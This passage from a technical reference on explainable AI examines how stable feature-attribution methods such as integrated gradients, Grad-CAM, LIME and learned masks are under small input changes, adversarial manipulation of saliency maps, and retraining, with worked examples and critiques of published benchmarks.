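The test set had only 300 images, so each accuracy has a sampling error of nearly 3 points. The evaluator's accuracy with masks from L2X, INVASE and BASE-X is therefore barely distinguishable from guessing, and the order of these three is not meaningful. REAL-X's lead of 16 points or more is too large to be chance.

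L2X showed ten blocks, a value missing from the paper's list of tested settings. A typical random mask shows far more, so L2X's EVAL-X score may again be too low. The comparison of REAL-X with INVASE and BASE-X is fairer than on the digits, because all three had the same penalty of 2.5 per block.

The last column comes from two radiologists, who each ranked the four explanations for 50 of the X-rays. They saw the explanations in random order and judged which selections gave enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X, which mostly selected blocks around the margins of the heart, came first almost every time. Doctors look there too, because they diagnose the condition by comparing the widths of the heart and chest.

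The agreement between the radiologists' judgement and the EVAL-X scores is valuable because the two have different weaknesses. A radiologist doesn't know any code that a selector and predictor may have developed, and has no trouble with sparse masks. But the radiologists ranked the explanations without diagnosing patients from them, so a mean rank of 1.08 doesn't establish that REAL-X's blocks were sufficient. They also judged whether the selected regions made medical sense. If a classifier had relied on a hospital's watermark in the corner of the image, an explanation that correctly showed the watermark would have ranked last.

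## Experiments that change the input slightly

The radiologists saw each X-ray once. A second X-ray of the same patient, taken a minute later, would differ slightly in noise and position, but the network would probably give the same diagnosis. A doctor would then expect the explanation to highlight much the same blocks, and input stability measures whether it does.

### Comparing two explanations

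Suppose a method scores five features of a patient record, and then scores them again after a small change to the record:

| Feature | Score before | Score after | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.40 | 0.38 | 1 | 1 |
| Blood pressure | 0.30 | 0.12 | 2 | 4 |
| Pulse | 0.15 | 0.30 | 3 | 2 |
| Weight | 0.10 | 0.14 | 4 | 3 |
| Temperature | 0.05 | 0.06 | 5 | 5 |

Rank correlation compares the two orders. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of feature $i$ and there are $n$ features, Spearman's version is

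$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

The squared differences add up to 6, so $\rho$ is 0.7. Identical orders give 1, and unrelated orders give 0 on average.

The Jaccard overlap uses only the top $k$ features. It is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in at least one of them. With $k=2$, the lists are age and blood pressure before the change, and age and pulse after it. They share one feature out of three, an overlap of 0.33. That is hardly better than chance, because two random pairs from five features have an average overlap of 0.30.

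Structural similarity is for images. It goes through the two maps patch by patch and compares their means $\mu$, their variances $\sigma^2$ and their covariance $\sigma_{12}$:

$$\frac{2\mu_1\mu_2+c_1}{\mu_1^2+\mu_2^2+c_1}\times\frac{2\sigma_{12}+c_2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+c_2}.$$

The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero. If we rescale each column of scores to run from 0 to 1 and treat it as one patch, the similarity is 0.64.

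The explanation is fairly stable under the same change by two measures but close to random by the third. The overlap matters most for instance-wise feature selection because the user sees only the list of selected features.

These comparisons make sense only when the prediction stays the same. If the classifier's prediction changes from "dog" to "wolf", the explanation should change too, and counting that change as instability would penalise a method for describing the model correctly. An unchanged top class is a weak requirement, though, because the probability of "dog" could fall from 0.95 to 0.40 and still be the highest.

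### One network, two codings

In the test by Kindermans and colleagues, introduced earlier, two networks make identical predictions. The first has three layers of 1,024 neurons and classifies handwritten digits, and the second classifies the same digits with 1 subtracted from every pixel. A neuron in the first layer computes $w\cdot x+b$, so adding $m$ to every input $x$ and changing $b$ to $b-w\cdot m$ leaves its output unchanged. Both networks classify 98.3% of digits correctly.

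A two-pixel example shows what happens to the explanations. Suppose the first network computes $3x_1+x_2$ and the image has a white pixel and a black one, $(1,0)$. In the new coding, the image is $(0,-1)$ and the second network computes $3x_1+x_2+4$. Both networks output 3.

| Method | Scores, first coding | Scores, second coding |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Input times gradient | (3, 0) | (0, -1) |
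| Integrated gradients, reference all zeros | (3, 0) | (0, -1) |
| Integrated gradients, reference black | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |

With a zero reference, all the credit moves from the white pixel to the black one. Kindermans and colleagues saw the same pattern on the digits. The maps from plain gradients stayed the same, as did those from Guided Backpropagation and PatternNet, two methods that trace which input patterns excite a network's neurons, but the maps from input times gradient changed. SmoothGrad behaved like the method it was applied to, so it was stable with gradients and unstable with integrated gradients that used a zero reference.

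Kindermans and colleagues tested a shift that differs from pixel to pixel. They drew a cat and calculated the shift that would make input times gradient return the cat as the explanation of one digit. They limited the shift to 0.3 per pixel so that the digit stayed visible. The cat appeared in the maps from input times gradient and in those from integrated gradients with either reference.

Integrated gradients returns exactly the same scores if the user shifts the reference by the same $m$ as the data, because the path then runs through the same images as before. The practical risk is software that fills in a default reference without checking how the data were prepared.

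The test also differs from the others in this section because it changes the network along with the input. It shows that a method can depend on something irrelevant to the prediction, but not how the explanation of a fixed network changes when the image changes slightly.

### Searching for a harmful change

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, kept the network fixed and looked for the change to an image that would most alter its explanation without changing the predicted label or changing any pixel by more than a small amount. The search works like training, except that it adjusts the pixels instead of the network's weights. Each step changes every pixel slightly in the direction that makes the new explanation less like the original.

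"Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile" tested small input changes with three goals: pushing the $k$ most important pixels down the ranking, moving the centre of the map as far as possible, and concentrating the scores in a region chosen beforehand. On two collections of photographs, changes too small to see produced very different maps for gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. The paper uses a pathology image to illustrate the harm. If a doctor uses the map to decide where to take a biopsy, an invisible change could send the needle to the wrong place, even though the diagnosis of "malignant" is still correct.

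Two years later, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can choose the whole map. They started from an image $x$ and a target map $h^t$, and minimised

$$\|h(x_{adv})-h^t\|^2+\gamma\,\|g(x_{adv})-g(x)\|^2,$$

where $h$ is the explanation and $g$ the network's output. The first term pulls the explanation towards the target and the second holds the output in place, with $\gamma$ setting the balance. This is a stricter condition than an unchanged label, since it covers the probabilities of all classes. In one case a picture of a dog got the explanation of a picture of a cat.

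Dombrowski and colleagues slightly changed 100 randomly chosen images for each of six methods, including gradients and integrated gradients, to make the explanation maps resemble target maps. The manipulated maps closely resembled their targets. No classification changed, and the output typically moved by about 0.001.

Both papers find small, harmful changes to ordinary images through deliberate searches that each take hundreds or thousands of steps, so they do not show that a camera would produce such a change by accident.

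### Curvature

A small change in the input can change an explanation completely while leaving the output the same. For example, let $f(x)=\max(x_1,x_2)$, which a network can compute as $x_2+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$. The output is 1.001 at both $(1.001,\,1)$ and $(1,\,1.001)$, but the gradient is $(1,0)$ at the first point and $(0,1)$ at the second, so saliency moves entirely from one feature to the other. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline does the same, even though it averages gradients along a straight path from the baseline, because $x_1$ is larger along the path to the first point and $x_2$ is larger along the path to the second.

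Dombrowski and colleagues describe geometrically how the gradient can change while the prediction stays the same. Inputs that produce the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. As the input moves along the surface, the gradient turns as fast as the surface bends. A step of 0.05 turns the gradient by 0.3 degrees on a circle of radius 10 and by 29 degrees on a circle of radius 0.1. In a ReLU network, the surfaces consist of flat pieces that meet at sharp kinks where the gradient jumps, like the corner of $\max(x_1,x_2)$.

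To get a guarantee, they replace ReLU with softplus, a rounded version:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z)=\frac1\beta\log(1+e^{\beta z}).$$

A large $\beta$ gives almost the original kink and a small one a gentle bend. Let $n$ be the gradient scaled to length 1, and let $p$ and $p_0$ be two nearby points on the surface. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that, provided the gradient doesn't vanish there,

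$$\|n(p)-n(p_0)\|\le|\lambda_{max}|\,d(p,p_0)\le\beta C\,d(p,p_0).$$

Here $\lambda_{max}$ is the sharpest curvature in the neighbourhood, $C$ depends on the network's weights, and $d$ is the distance along the surface. That distance can be much longer than the straight line between two images that look alike, which allows the explanation to change more. The result is an upper limit, so high curvature makes unstable explanations possible but doesn't guarantee them.

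### Ordinary changes to photographs

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, tested changes that cameras and websites make to images. They rotated each photograph by 15 degrees, moved it sideways by 20 pixels, made it 1.5 times as bright, added noise, or compressed it heavily as a JPEG file. They compared the maps from before and after a change only if the network's top class stayed the same. Since this filter depends on the network and not on the explanation method, they tested every method on the same pairs of images.

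The benchmark covers four networks, three collections of photographs and four methods: integrated gradients, Grad-CAM, LIME and GradientSHAP, which estimates Shapley scores from gradients. These are the averages for ImageNet, where the networks were at least working on the kind of image they had trained on:

| Method | Structural similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
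| Grad-CAM | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

The correlations here are lower than the published ones because Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar rescale rank correlation to run from 0 to 1, so a random order gets 0.5. Their 0.60 for integrated gradients is a correlation of only 0.21, and they describe it as moderate stability, which seems too generous. An overlap of 0.06 means that two lists of 100 typically share about 11 entries. Two random lists would share almost none, because the 100 come from 150,528 pixel values, but a user who relied on such a list would still see most of it replaced.

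Grad-CAM ranked first for every network and every collection, partly because it computes only a 7 × 7 grid of numbers and stretches it over the photograph, so small disturbances average out within each cell. The test also seems to compare maps pixel by pixel without rotating them back after a rotation. A 15-degree rotation moves a pixel that is 100 pixels from the centre by about 26 pixels. A precise explanation that followed the object perfectly would therefore count as unstable, while a Grad-CAM map, whose cells are 32 pixels wide, would change much less. This weakens the paper's finding that geometric changes disturb explanations more than changes in brightness or noise do.

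LIME has the opposite problem with the top 100. It gives one score to a whole patch of the photograph, so the 100 highest values usually lie in a single patch, and the overlap drops sharply when another patch scores highest.

Some of the benchmark's figures can't be right. The reported average share of ImageNet pairs that passed the filter is 63%, but even the highest pass rates for the five changes average only 41%. Grad-CAM's mean overall score on ImageNet is listed as 0.722, which is lower than the 0.790 listed for the worst of the four networks. On the COCO photographs, the networks got a new final layer but no fine-tuning, so their predictions probably meant little. Modest corrections wouldn't eliminate the large gap between Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, but small differences in the table aren't reliable.

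Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar stress that even a correct version of such an experiment would measure only consistency. In Tan's test on handwritten 3s and 8s, Grad-CAM's selections preserved the network's predictions least well, while the unstable saliency maps did better.

### What smoothing gains and costs

Given the curvature argument, one remedy is to explain a smoother version of the network. Dombrowski and colleagues replace ReLU with softplus, typically with $\beta$ around 1, only when computing the explanation, so the classifier itself is unchanged. On manipulated images, this restored the original maps. An attacker who knew about the smoothing could attack the smoothed explanation directly, but with noticeably less success.

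For a network with a single layer, replacing ReLU with softplus provably gives the same explanation as SmoothGrad with infinitely many noisy copies of the input and a suitable kind of noise. In deeper networks, the two methods only give explanations that look similar. Softplus needs one backward pass for each explanation, while SmoothGrad usually needs 10 to 50.

For $\max(x_1,x_2)$ with $\beta=1$, both points near the corner now have gradients of about $(0.50,\,0.50)$, so the explanation no longer jumps between them. But at $(3,1)$ the smoothed gradient is $(0.88,\,0.12)$, which attributes some importance to $x_2$ even though small changes in $x_2$ don't affect the real function there. Smoothing makes explanations more stable by describing the function's behaviour over a neighbourhood instead of at a point, so the explanation is wrong about the point wherever the two differ.

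Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, build smoothing into the path. As the input moves from the reference to the image, the network's output changes a little at each step. Their method, ERIG, divides that change among the features in shares of

$$w_i=\frac{\exp(g_i^2/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(g_j^2/\tau)},$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient for feature $i$ and $\tau$ is a temperature. For the coin gradient $(1,0,-1)$, a temperature of 0.1 gives shares of 50%, 0% and 50%. At 3, the value they recommend, the shares are 37%, 26% and 37%, and at 100 they are practically equal.

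Myana and colleagues compared ERIG with integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and IDGI, an earlier variant of integrated gradients that gives each pixel a share proportional to its squared gradient. For each of 100 ImageNet photographs, they drew 50 random changes of up to 0.1 per pixel value and recorded the largest effect on the pixel scores. They don't mention excluding changes that altered the network's prediction. The insertion score comes from a separate test that starts with an uninformative image, reveals the pixels from highest score to lowest, and averages the network's confidence along the way. A higher insertion score is better.

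| Network | Method | Absolute change | Relative change | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | Integrated gradients | 0.687 | 30.3 | 0.395 |
| ResNet101 | SmoothGrad | 0.139 | 102.3 | 0.183 |
| ResNet101 | IDGI | 0.010 | 18.7 | 0.492 |
| ResNet101 | ERIG | 0.000086 | 1.1 | 0.489 |
| ViT-Base | Integrated gradients | 0.468 | 20.6 | 0.535 |
| ViT-Base | SmoothGrad | 0.045 | 12.5 | 0.367 |
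| ViT-Base | IDGI | 0.0093 | 15.9 | 0.692 |
| ViT-Base | ERIG | 0.00030 | 4.9 | 0.693 |

Absolute change is the measure by Yeh and colleagues described at the start of this reference, except that it limits the size of the input change differently. Halving every score also halves the absolute change. ERIG spreads credit over so many pixels that each score is tiny, so it would do well on this measure even if it were no steadier. Relative change removes this advantage by dividing the proportional change in the scores by the proportional change in the input. With this measure, ERIG's lead over integrated gradients shrinks from about 8,000-fold to 28-fold on ResNet101, and from about 1,600-fold to 4-fold on ViT-Base. The remaining gain is still considerable if an independent test confirms it, since Myana and colleagues were testing their own method.

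ERIG's insertion scores are similar to IDGI's, but this doesn't show that its stability comes without a loss of accuracy. Insertion uses only the order of the pixels, and at each step along the path both methods order them by squared gradient, whatever ERIG's temperature, so similar scores are expected. The methods differ in how much credit they give each pixel. In the coin example, ERIG gives $x_2$ 26% of the credit at a point where its gradient is zero, which no test based on ranking alone can detect. Raising the temperature further makes the maps less noisy, but Myana and colleagues found that fidelity and the match with the object's outline were best at about 3 and got worse above it. At the extreme, every pixel gets the same score, so the map is stable but can't show which pixels matter.

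Compared with integrated gradients, SmoothGrad had a lower absolute change on all six ImageNet networks but a lower relative change on only four, and its insertion score was worse on all six. Smoothing may not account for all of the difference in insertion score, because SmoothGrad normally averages plain gradients, which aren't in the comparison. When Hooker and colleagues retrained on only the top tenth of the pixels in bird photographs, smoothing plain gradients raised accuracy. The two tests therefore give conflicting results on whether smoothing makes the ranking worse.

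Singhi and Kumari did not invent IDGI, so their test of it is more independent. They compressed photographs as JPEG files at 75% quality, a milder change than the one in the 2026 benchmark, and measured the squared difference between the maps before and after. Adding IDGI to integrated gradients greatly reduced the difference and raised the insertion score on the same network from 0.135 to 0.419. The difference is again an absolute measure, so it probably overstates IDGI's stability. Singhi and Kumari began studying stability because Guided IG, a variant that chooses its path as it goes, gave visibly different maps for the same image on a GPU and a CPU. Rounding errors were presumably enough to change the explanation.

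### When the explanation is a mask

In its last step, L2X keeps only the $k$ features with the largest weights. Suppose $k$ is 2 and the selector gives the three coins weights of 2.00, 1.01 and 0.99. The explanation is then $x_1$ and $x_2$. If a slight change to the input turns the weights into 2.00, 0.99 and 1.01, the explanation becomes $x_1$ and $x_3$. Two of the weights have each changed by 0.02, and the overlap between the masks is one third.

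The mask can't change if every weight moves by less than half the gap between the weights of the last feature selected and the first one left out. In this example, half the gap is 0.01. A film review with 400 word positions is likely to have several words close to the cutoff, so a small change to the input may replace a few words in a ten-word explanation and leave the rest unchanged. The same applies to top-$k$ lists made from saliency or integrated gradients scores.

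INVASE doesn't select a fixed number of features. With a cut-off of 0.5, a feature whose selection probability falls from 0.51 to 0.49 drops out, and no other feature has to replace it. If the user draws the mask at random instead, the explanation can change without any change to the input. A feature with a selection probability of 0.9 will appear in only one of two independent draws 18% of the time.

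Encoding complicates the interpretation of any such test. Suppose a selector shows $x_1$ when $y=+1$ and $x_2$ when $y=-1$. Its mask depends only on the class, so if the experimenter keeps only pairs with an unchanged prediction, the mask never changes and the selector gets a perfect score for input stability. The correct explanation might score lower, because it has to change when the input crosses a point where the relevant features change, as in the café at 20°C. A high stability score for a learned mask could therefore be a symptom of encoding.

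Measurements are scarce. The closest come from *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-Class Model Interpretation* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022). Their method, AIM, trains a selector as L2X does, but uses it to generate masked copies of each document. Another network learns from these copies how much each word counts towards each class. The explanation is the ten words with the largest weights for the predicted class, so AIM still has a hard cutoff. Unlike L2X, though, it isn't trained for one particular $k$. Vo and colleagues found that an L2X selector trained to pick five words could choose some that a selector trained to pick ten left out.

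The stability test matched each document with 20 others that had the same predicted label, ten with similar wording and ten with similar meaning, and measured the overlap between their lists of top ten features. The test also included VIBI, another learned-mask method, and FI, which derives its scores from gradients.

| Method | Film reviews | Hate speech | News articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 6.1% | 6.7% | 6.5% |
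| L2X | 4.5% | 3.4% | 6.0% |
| FI | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| LIME | 1.4% | 4.4% | 3.5% |
| VIBI | 0.6% | 2.4% | 1.7% |

An overlap of 4.5% means that two lists of ten share less than one word on average. This doesn't prove that L2X is unstable, because two different reviews may have few words in common. A selector could also raise its score by always preferring words such as "great" and "worst", regardless of which words the classifier relied on in a particular review. The table provides some evidence about consistency between similar documents, but not about the effect of slightly changing one document.

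None of the experiments in this section tests L2X or INVASE on the same small input changes as saliency or integrated gradients. The comparison of L2X with FI comes closest. L2X has higher overlap than FI on film reviews and news articles. It also leads on hate speech, but by less than the variation that Vo and colleagues report for its score. Because FI is only one gradient method, these results can't establish whether learned masks or gradient methods are more stable.

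## Experiments that repeat or randomise the training

Retraining a model can also change the explanation for the same input. Suppose a hospital retrains its risk model every year. This year's model gives a patient the same risk as last year's, but the explanation now lists pulse and weight instead of age and blood pressure. The doctor can't tell which list to act on. Retraining stability measures how little an explanation changes in such a case.

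### What can change between two runs

Two explanations of the same prediction can differ for at least four reasons. The network may have been trained with a different random seed, which determines its initial weights and the order in which it receives the training examples. The training sample may also differ, as may the hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the number of layers. Some explanation methods also use random numbers.

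LIME fits its linear model to randomly altered copies of the input. *S-LIME* (2021) ran it 100 times on one case from a breast cancer dataset, keeping the random forest fixed and generating 1,000 altered copies per run. Each run selected five features, but only three were selected consistently. Because the forest was fixed, all of this variation came from LIME itself. *The best way to select features?* (2020) describes TreeExplainer, which computes Shapley scores for decision trees without random sampling. Its ranking never changes for a fixed forest, but it does change across cross-validation folds because each fold trains a different forest.

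| What somebody repeats | LIME | Integrated gradients | L2X |
|---|---|---|---|
| only the explanation | can change | same | same |
| the selector's training | no selector | no selector | can change |
| the classifier's training | can change | can change | can change |

Apart from rounding errors, integrated gradients always gives the same scores for a fixed model, input and reference. A trained L2X selector is also deterministic, since it draws random masks only during training. But repeating the training can produce a different selector for the same classifier.

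One can separate the two kinds of training. Let $s$ be 1 if the explanation of a given input includes a certain feature and 0 otherwise, and let $C$ be the trained classifier. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(s)=\mathbb{E}_C\left[\mathrm{Var}(s\mid C)\right]+\mathrm{Var}_C\left(\mathbb{E}[s\mid C]\right).$$

The first term is the variation from retraining the selector, which is zero for integrated gradients. The second is the variation from retraining the classifier. Suppose the selector picks the feature in 90% of its runs for half of all classifiers, and in 50% of its runs for the other half. The first term is then 0.17 and the second 0.04, so most of the instability would remain even if the hospital never changed its classifier.

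### Same labels, different gradients

Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) prove in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* that two classifiers can give every input the same label and still have unrelated gradients almost everywhere. For instance, suppose the correct label is the sign of $x_1$. A classifier could output $1+0.5\sin x_2$ when $x_1$ is positive and $-1+0.5\sin x_2$ when it is negative, with a very steep join between the two. The sign of the output is always right, because the sine term is too small to change it. But away from the join the output varies only with $x_2$, so saliency ranks the irrelevant feature first.

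Integrated gradients does better here if the reference is zero, because the path starts at the join and covers the steep rise. It gives $x_1$ a score of about 1 and $x_2$ a score of at most 0.5 in absolute value.

The proof shows only that such pairs of classifiers exist. To see whether training produces them, Black and colleagues compared the saliency of networks that differed only in their random seed or in a single training example. On German Credit, a dataset for predicting credit risk, models of similar accuracy agreed on fewer than two of their five most important features on average. The dataset has 20 attributes, so two random lists of five would share 1.25 attributes on average. Splitting each categorical attribute into several inputs, as is common, would lower this chance overlap, but the models' agreement is poor either way.

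Black and colleagues propose training several networks and combining their predictions by vote. If the vote is too close, the ensemble gives no prediction. With ten networks, two classes and a significance threshold of 5%, at least nine networks must agree. In most cases, ensembles of ten gave no prediction for 1 to 5% of inputs, and their predictions never differed on the rest. The guarantee of consistency applies only to the labels, not to the feature scores, though Black and colleagues report that simple ensembling doubled agreement on key measures, averaged over their experiments.

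Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, had already studied text models in this way and found that the seed can make explanations from gradients, LIME and attention weights inconsistent. Averaging the network's weights during training cut the standard deviation of its performance by 72%. That figure describes the predictions, which can become steadier without the explanations doing so.

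### Averaging the scores of good models

In *Ensembling improves stability and power of feature selection for deep learning models*, Gyawali, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested gradients, DeepLIFT and LIME on handwritten digits and on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They trained each network five times from different initial weights and kept the version with the lowest validation loss from each run. They then averaged the absolute scores over a sample of test images to get one global score per pixel, and correlated these scores between runs. They describe the scores as uncorrelated for both datasets and all three methods.

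Averaging the scores from every epoch (each full pass through the training data) raised the correlation considerably for the digits but only a little for the photographs. Because all the epochs come from one run, averaging can remove fluctuations within that run but not the differences that the initial weights cause throughout it. This may be why the photographs gained so little.

Gyawali and colleagues also found that pixels with weak or strongly correlated scores were the least stable. The result for weak pixels follows partly from their measure of instability, which divides the standard deviation of a pixel's score by the score's mean. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the instability is 1 if the mean is 0.1, but 0.1 if the mean is 1. Some of the instability on the digits may also be harmless. If black is coded as zero, a pixel that is black in every training image never affects the training,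 so its gradient still depends on its random initial weights.

Gyawali and colleagues tested whether averaging also improves feature selection, using simulated data with 1,000 examples and 500 correlated features, 25 of which determined the response. To decide how many features to select, they gave the network a knockoff of each feature, a synthetic copy that has the same correlations with the other features but adds no information about the response. A feature is selected if its score exceeds its knockoff's by at least a threshold, which is set to keep the expected false discovery rate below a chosen level, here 20%.

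Three network depths, 100 penalty settings and 300 epochs gave 90,000 models for each simulated dataset. These are the true positive rates for signals of medium strength:

| Scores used for the selection | True positive rate | Relevant features found, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| the model with the lowest validation loss | 52.7% | 13.2 |
| average over the models with the lowest loss | 55.9% | 14.0 |
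| average over "influential" models | 60.0% | 15.0 |
| the best single model, chosen in hindsight | 61.5% | 15.4 |

The third row is for models drawn at random, favouring those with high statistical leverage, which roughly means that their scores are unusual. Averaging found one or two more relevant features than the usual choice of model. The first and last rows also show that the most accurate model wasn't the one whose scores selected features best, so choosing a model by its predictions found about two fewer relevant features.

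In five runs that differed only in their initial weights, the selected features varied at every signal strength, and most when the signals were weak. Averaging also reduced this variation. This check used only one simulated dataset and one hyperparameter setting per signal strength.

Averaging can do harm if it includes poor models. On a dataset of 7,596 proteins for detecting Alzheimer's disease, the method selected 46 proteins using the model with the lowest loss, 60 or 61 using averages over good models, and only eight using an average over every model. Gyawali and colleagues treat a longer list as better because the method controls false discoveries. That is reasonable if the knockoffs are accurate, but for real data researchers have to estimate the distribution that the knockoffs imitate. Gyawali and colleagues also claim an improvement on all three of their real datasets for both ways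 of choosing good models, although on the diabetes data one of these led to six selected features, the same number as the single best model.

All these selections are global, and so are the rankings by Passemiers and colleagues, who averaged scores over ten resampled training sets. Averaging might help less for a single patient, whose scores are not averaged over many inputs.

### Three runs on network traffic

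A stability score computed over several runs may have nothing to do with retraining. *A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security* (Arreche and Abdallah, 2025) compares integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) as explanations of networks that detect attacks in internet traffic. LRP passes a network's output back layer by layer and divides it among the neurons so that the total stays the same. The paper's stability score is the share of the top $k$ features that appear in all three runs.

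| Dataset | Features | k | Integrated gradients | DeepLIFT | LRP | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CICIDS-2017 | 78 | 20 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.07 |
| NSL-KDD | 41 | 20 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.24 |
| RoEduNet-SIMARGL2021 | 29 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

The last column gives the expected score for three random lists. On CICIDS-2017, the lists from the three runs had 11 features in common when using integrated gradients and 13 when using LRP, a difference of two features in a single set of three runs.

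Arreche and Abdallah don't mention retraining the network between runs. They say the runs took place under identical conditions, and attribute the lower scores for global rankings to chance differences between the sets of traffic records they explained. For a single record, all three methods scored 1.00 on every dataset, as they should if the network, the input and the reference stay the same. The 0.55 therefore seems to measure how much a global ranking depends on which records go into it.

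How they built the rankings probably made this worse. For integrated gradients and LRP, they summed the signed scores over all records, so a feature that counts for an attack in some records and against it in others can end up near zero. This happens to all three coins, and in a finite sample only chance would decide their order. The DeepLIFT ranking came from a summary plot in the SHAP software, which normally averages absolute values, so that ranking isn't quite comparable with the other two.

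### Resampling the training data

Wallsberger, Knauer and Matzka (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Beyond Feature Attributions*, did vary the data. They drew 100 bootstrap samples, each made by drawing examples at random with replacement, and selected the top $k$ features on each. They measured the agreement with the chance-corrected score by Nogueira and colleagues. If $d$ is the number of features, $\bar k$ the average number selected and $s_f^2$ the variance of feature $f$'s selection across runs, the score is

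$$1-\frac{\sum_f s_f^2}{\bar k\,(1-\bar k/d)}.$$

Suppose three runs on the coins select $\{x_1,x_3\}$, $\{x_1,x_3\}$ and $\{x_1,x_2\}$. The pairs of runs share 2, 1 and 1 coins, an average of 4/3. Selecting two coins at random in each run would give the same average, so the score is 0, even though every run selected $x_1$.

Wallsberger and colleagues used synthetic data and XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. The models separated the two classes perfectly, with an average area under the ROC curve of 1.0. With 100 examples of the rarer class per feature, three ways of ranking features by Shapley values had stability scores of only 0.73 to 0.74, and hardly any sample gave the right set of features. With 200 per feature, two of the methods scored above 0.8 and usually selected the right set, but the score for ranking by mean absolute SHAP scores fell to 0.69, and that method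 rarely selected the right set. So perfect predictions didn't guarantee a stable or correct set, even with 20,000 examples.

A stable list wasn't always correct either. The same paper tested a greedy search, which builds up a feature set step by step, on a simpler model. With few examples per feature, it was the most stable method, scoring 0.88, but no method consistently found the right features. On a second dataset, which had more examples per feature because it had 14 features instead of 53, the greedy search scored 0.67 and an exhaustive search for the best set scored 0.94. These experiments use neither gradients nor learned masks, so they provide little evidence about which family is more stable.

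### Scrambled weights and shuffled labels

An explanation that ignores the model stays the same however often the model is retrained. An edge detector, for example, gives the same map of a photograph whatever a classifier has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) therefore erased what a network had learned and checked whether its explanations changed, whereas the usual test checks whether explanations stay the same after retraining.

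The first version of the experiment replaced the network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared each new saliency map with the original. The second version trained a new network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on test images, so its explanations should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

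Gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Randomising the weights barely changed the maps from Guided Backpropagation or from its combination with Grad-CAM. Guided Backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero as they pass back through the network.

The result for integrated gradients depends on whether the comparison keeps the signs of the attributions. When only absolute values were compared, the rank correlation with the original map stayed high, and the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised. The correlation between signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

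Multiplying by the input explains this. About 19% of the pixels in a digit image aren't black, and every black pixel scores zero if the reference is black. Two maps can be simulated by treating the other pixels as white and multiplying each by a random gradient, drawn independently for each pixel and map. If pixels are ranked by absolute value, both maps put all the white pixels above all the black ones, which gives a rank correlation of 0.985 even though the gradients are unrelated. If the signs are kept, half of the white pixels go to the top of each ranking and half to the bottom, independently in the two maps, and the correlation is zero on average.

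A high correlation between saliency maps before and after retraining can be uninformative. For example, a correlation of 0.98 between the absolute integrated-gradients maps of a digit classifier and its retrained copy is evidence of almost nothing about the classifier. A network with random weights is a useful baseline, and the two trained networks should agree with each other clearly more than either agrees with the random one.

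Other papers soon questioned the tests. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that the outcome depends on the images. If an image contains a single object, the maps of a trained network and a random one may both cover it because there is nothing else to highlight. The paper combined two objects in each image and trained one network to classify the first and another to classify the second. Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients then both passed, highlighting the object that determined the label. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the result also depends on whether a method multiplies by the input and on how the experimenter draws the random weights.

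Edges can appear in a network's gradient map before any training. Adebayo and colleagues show that with a single layer of random filters, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby neurons are active, and that pattern changes at an edge. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) tested maps from a completely randomised network by deleting pixels in order of their scores. These maps did slightly better than random noise, so some of an explanation's apparent quality can come from the network's architecture.

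Researchers still use the test, for instance in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). It can detect an explanation that ignores the model, but passing it proves little, because a method that returned fresh random scores every time would also pass. A learned mask that encodes the label could also pass the version with shuffled labels, because new labels would produce different masks.

### Interchangeable codes

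Retraining is a particular problem for masks that encode the class. By the encoding lemma, a selector and predictor trained together can classify every image correctly from one selected pixel, using any assignment of pixels to classes that the two networks share. There are about $8\times10^{28}$ ways to assign ten digits to different pixels in a 784-pixel image. All of them allow perfect accuracy with the same number of selected pixels, so the objective does not determine which one training finds.

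Suppose two training runs each picked one of these codes at random. The chance that both use the same pixel for a given digit is 1/784, so across ten digits they would agree on an average of 10/784, or about 0.013 digits. Nearly all their explanations would therefore differ, even though both predictors would be perfect.

This is only an illustration, because real training doesn't choose codes uniformly at random. L2X's predictor receives the same input for a hidden pixel as for a black one, so a useful code needs pixels that are usually bright for the digits they represent. But even if both runs drew their ten pixels from the same 20, they would use the same pixel for only 0.5 of the ten digits on average.

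Giving the masks from one training run to the predictor from the other can expose a code. The predictor would fail on them if it had learned a different code, but features that determine the class by their values should work with both predictors.

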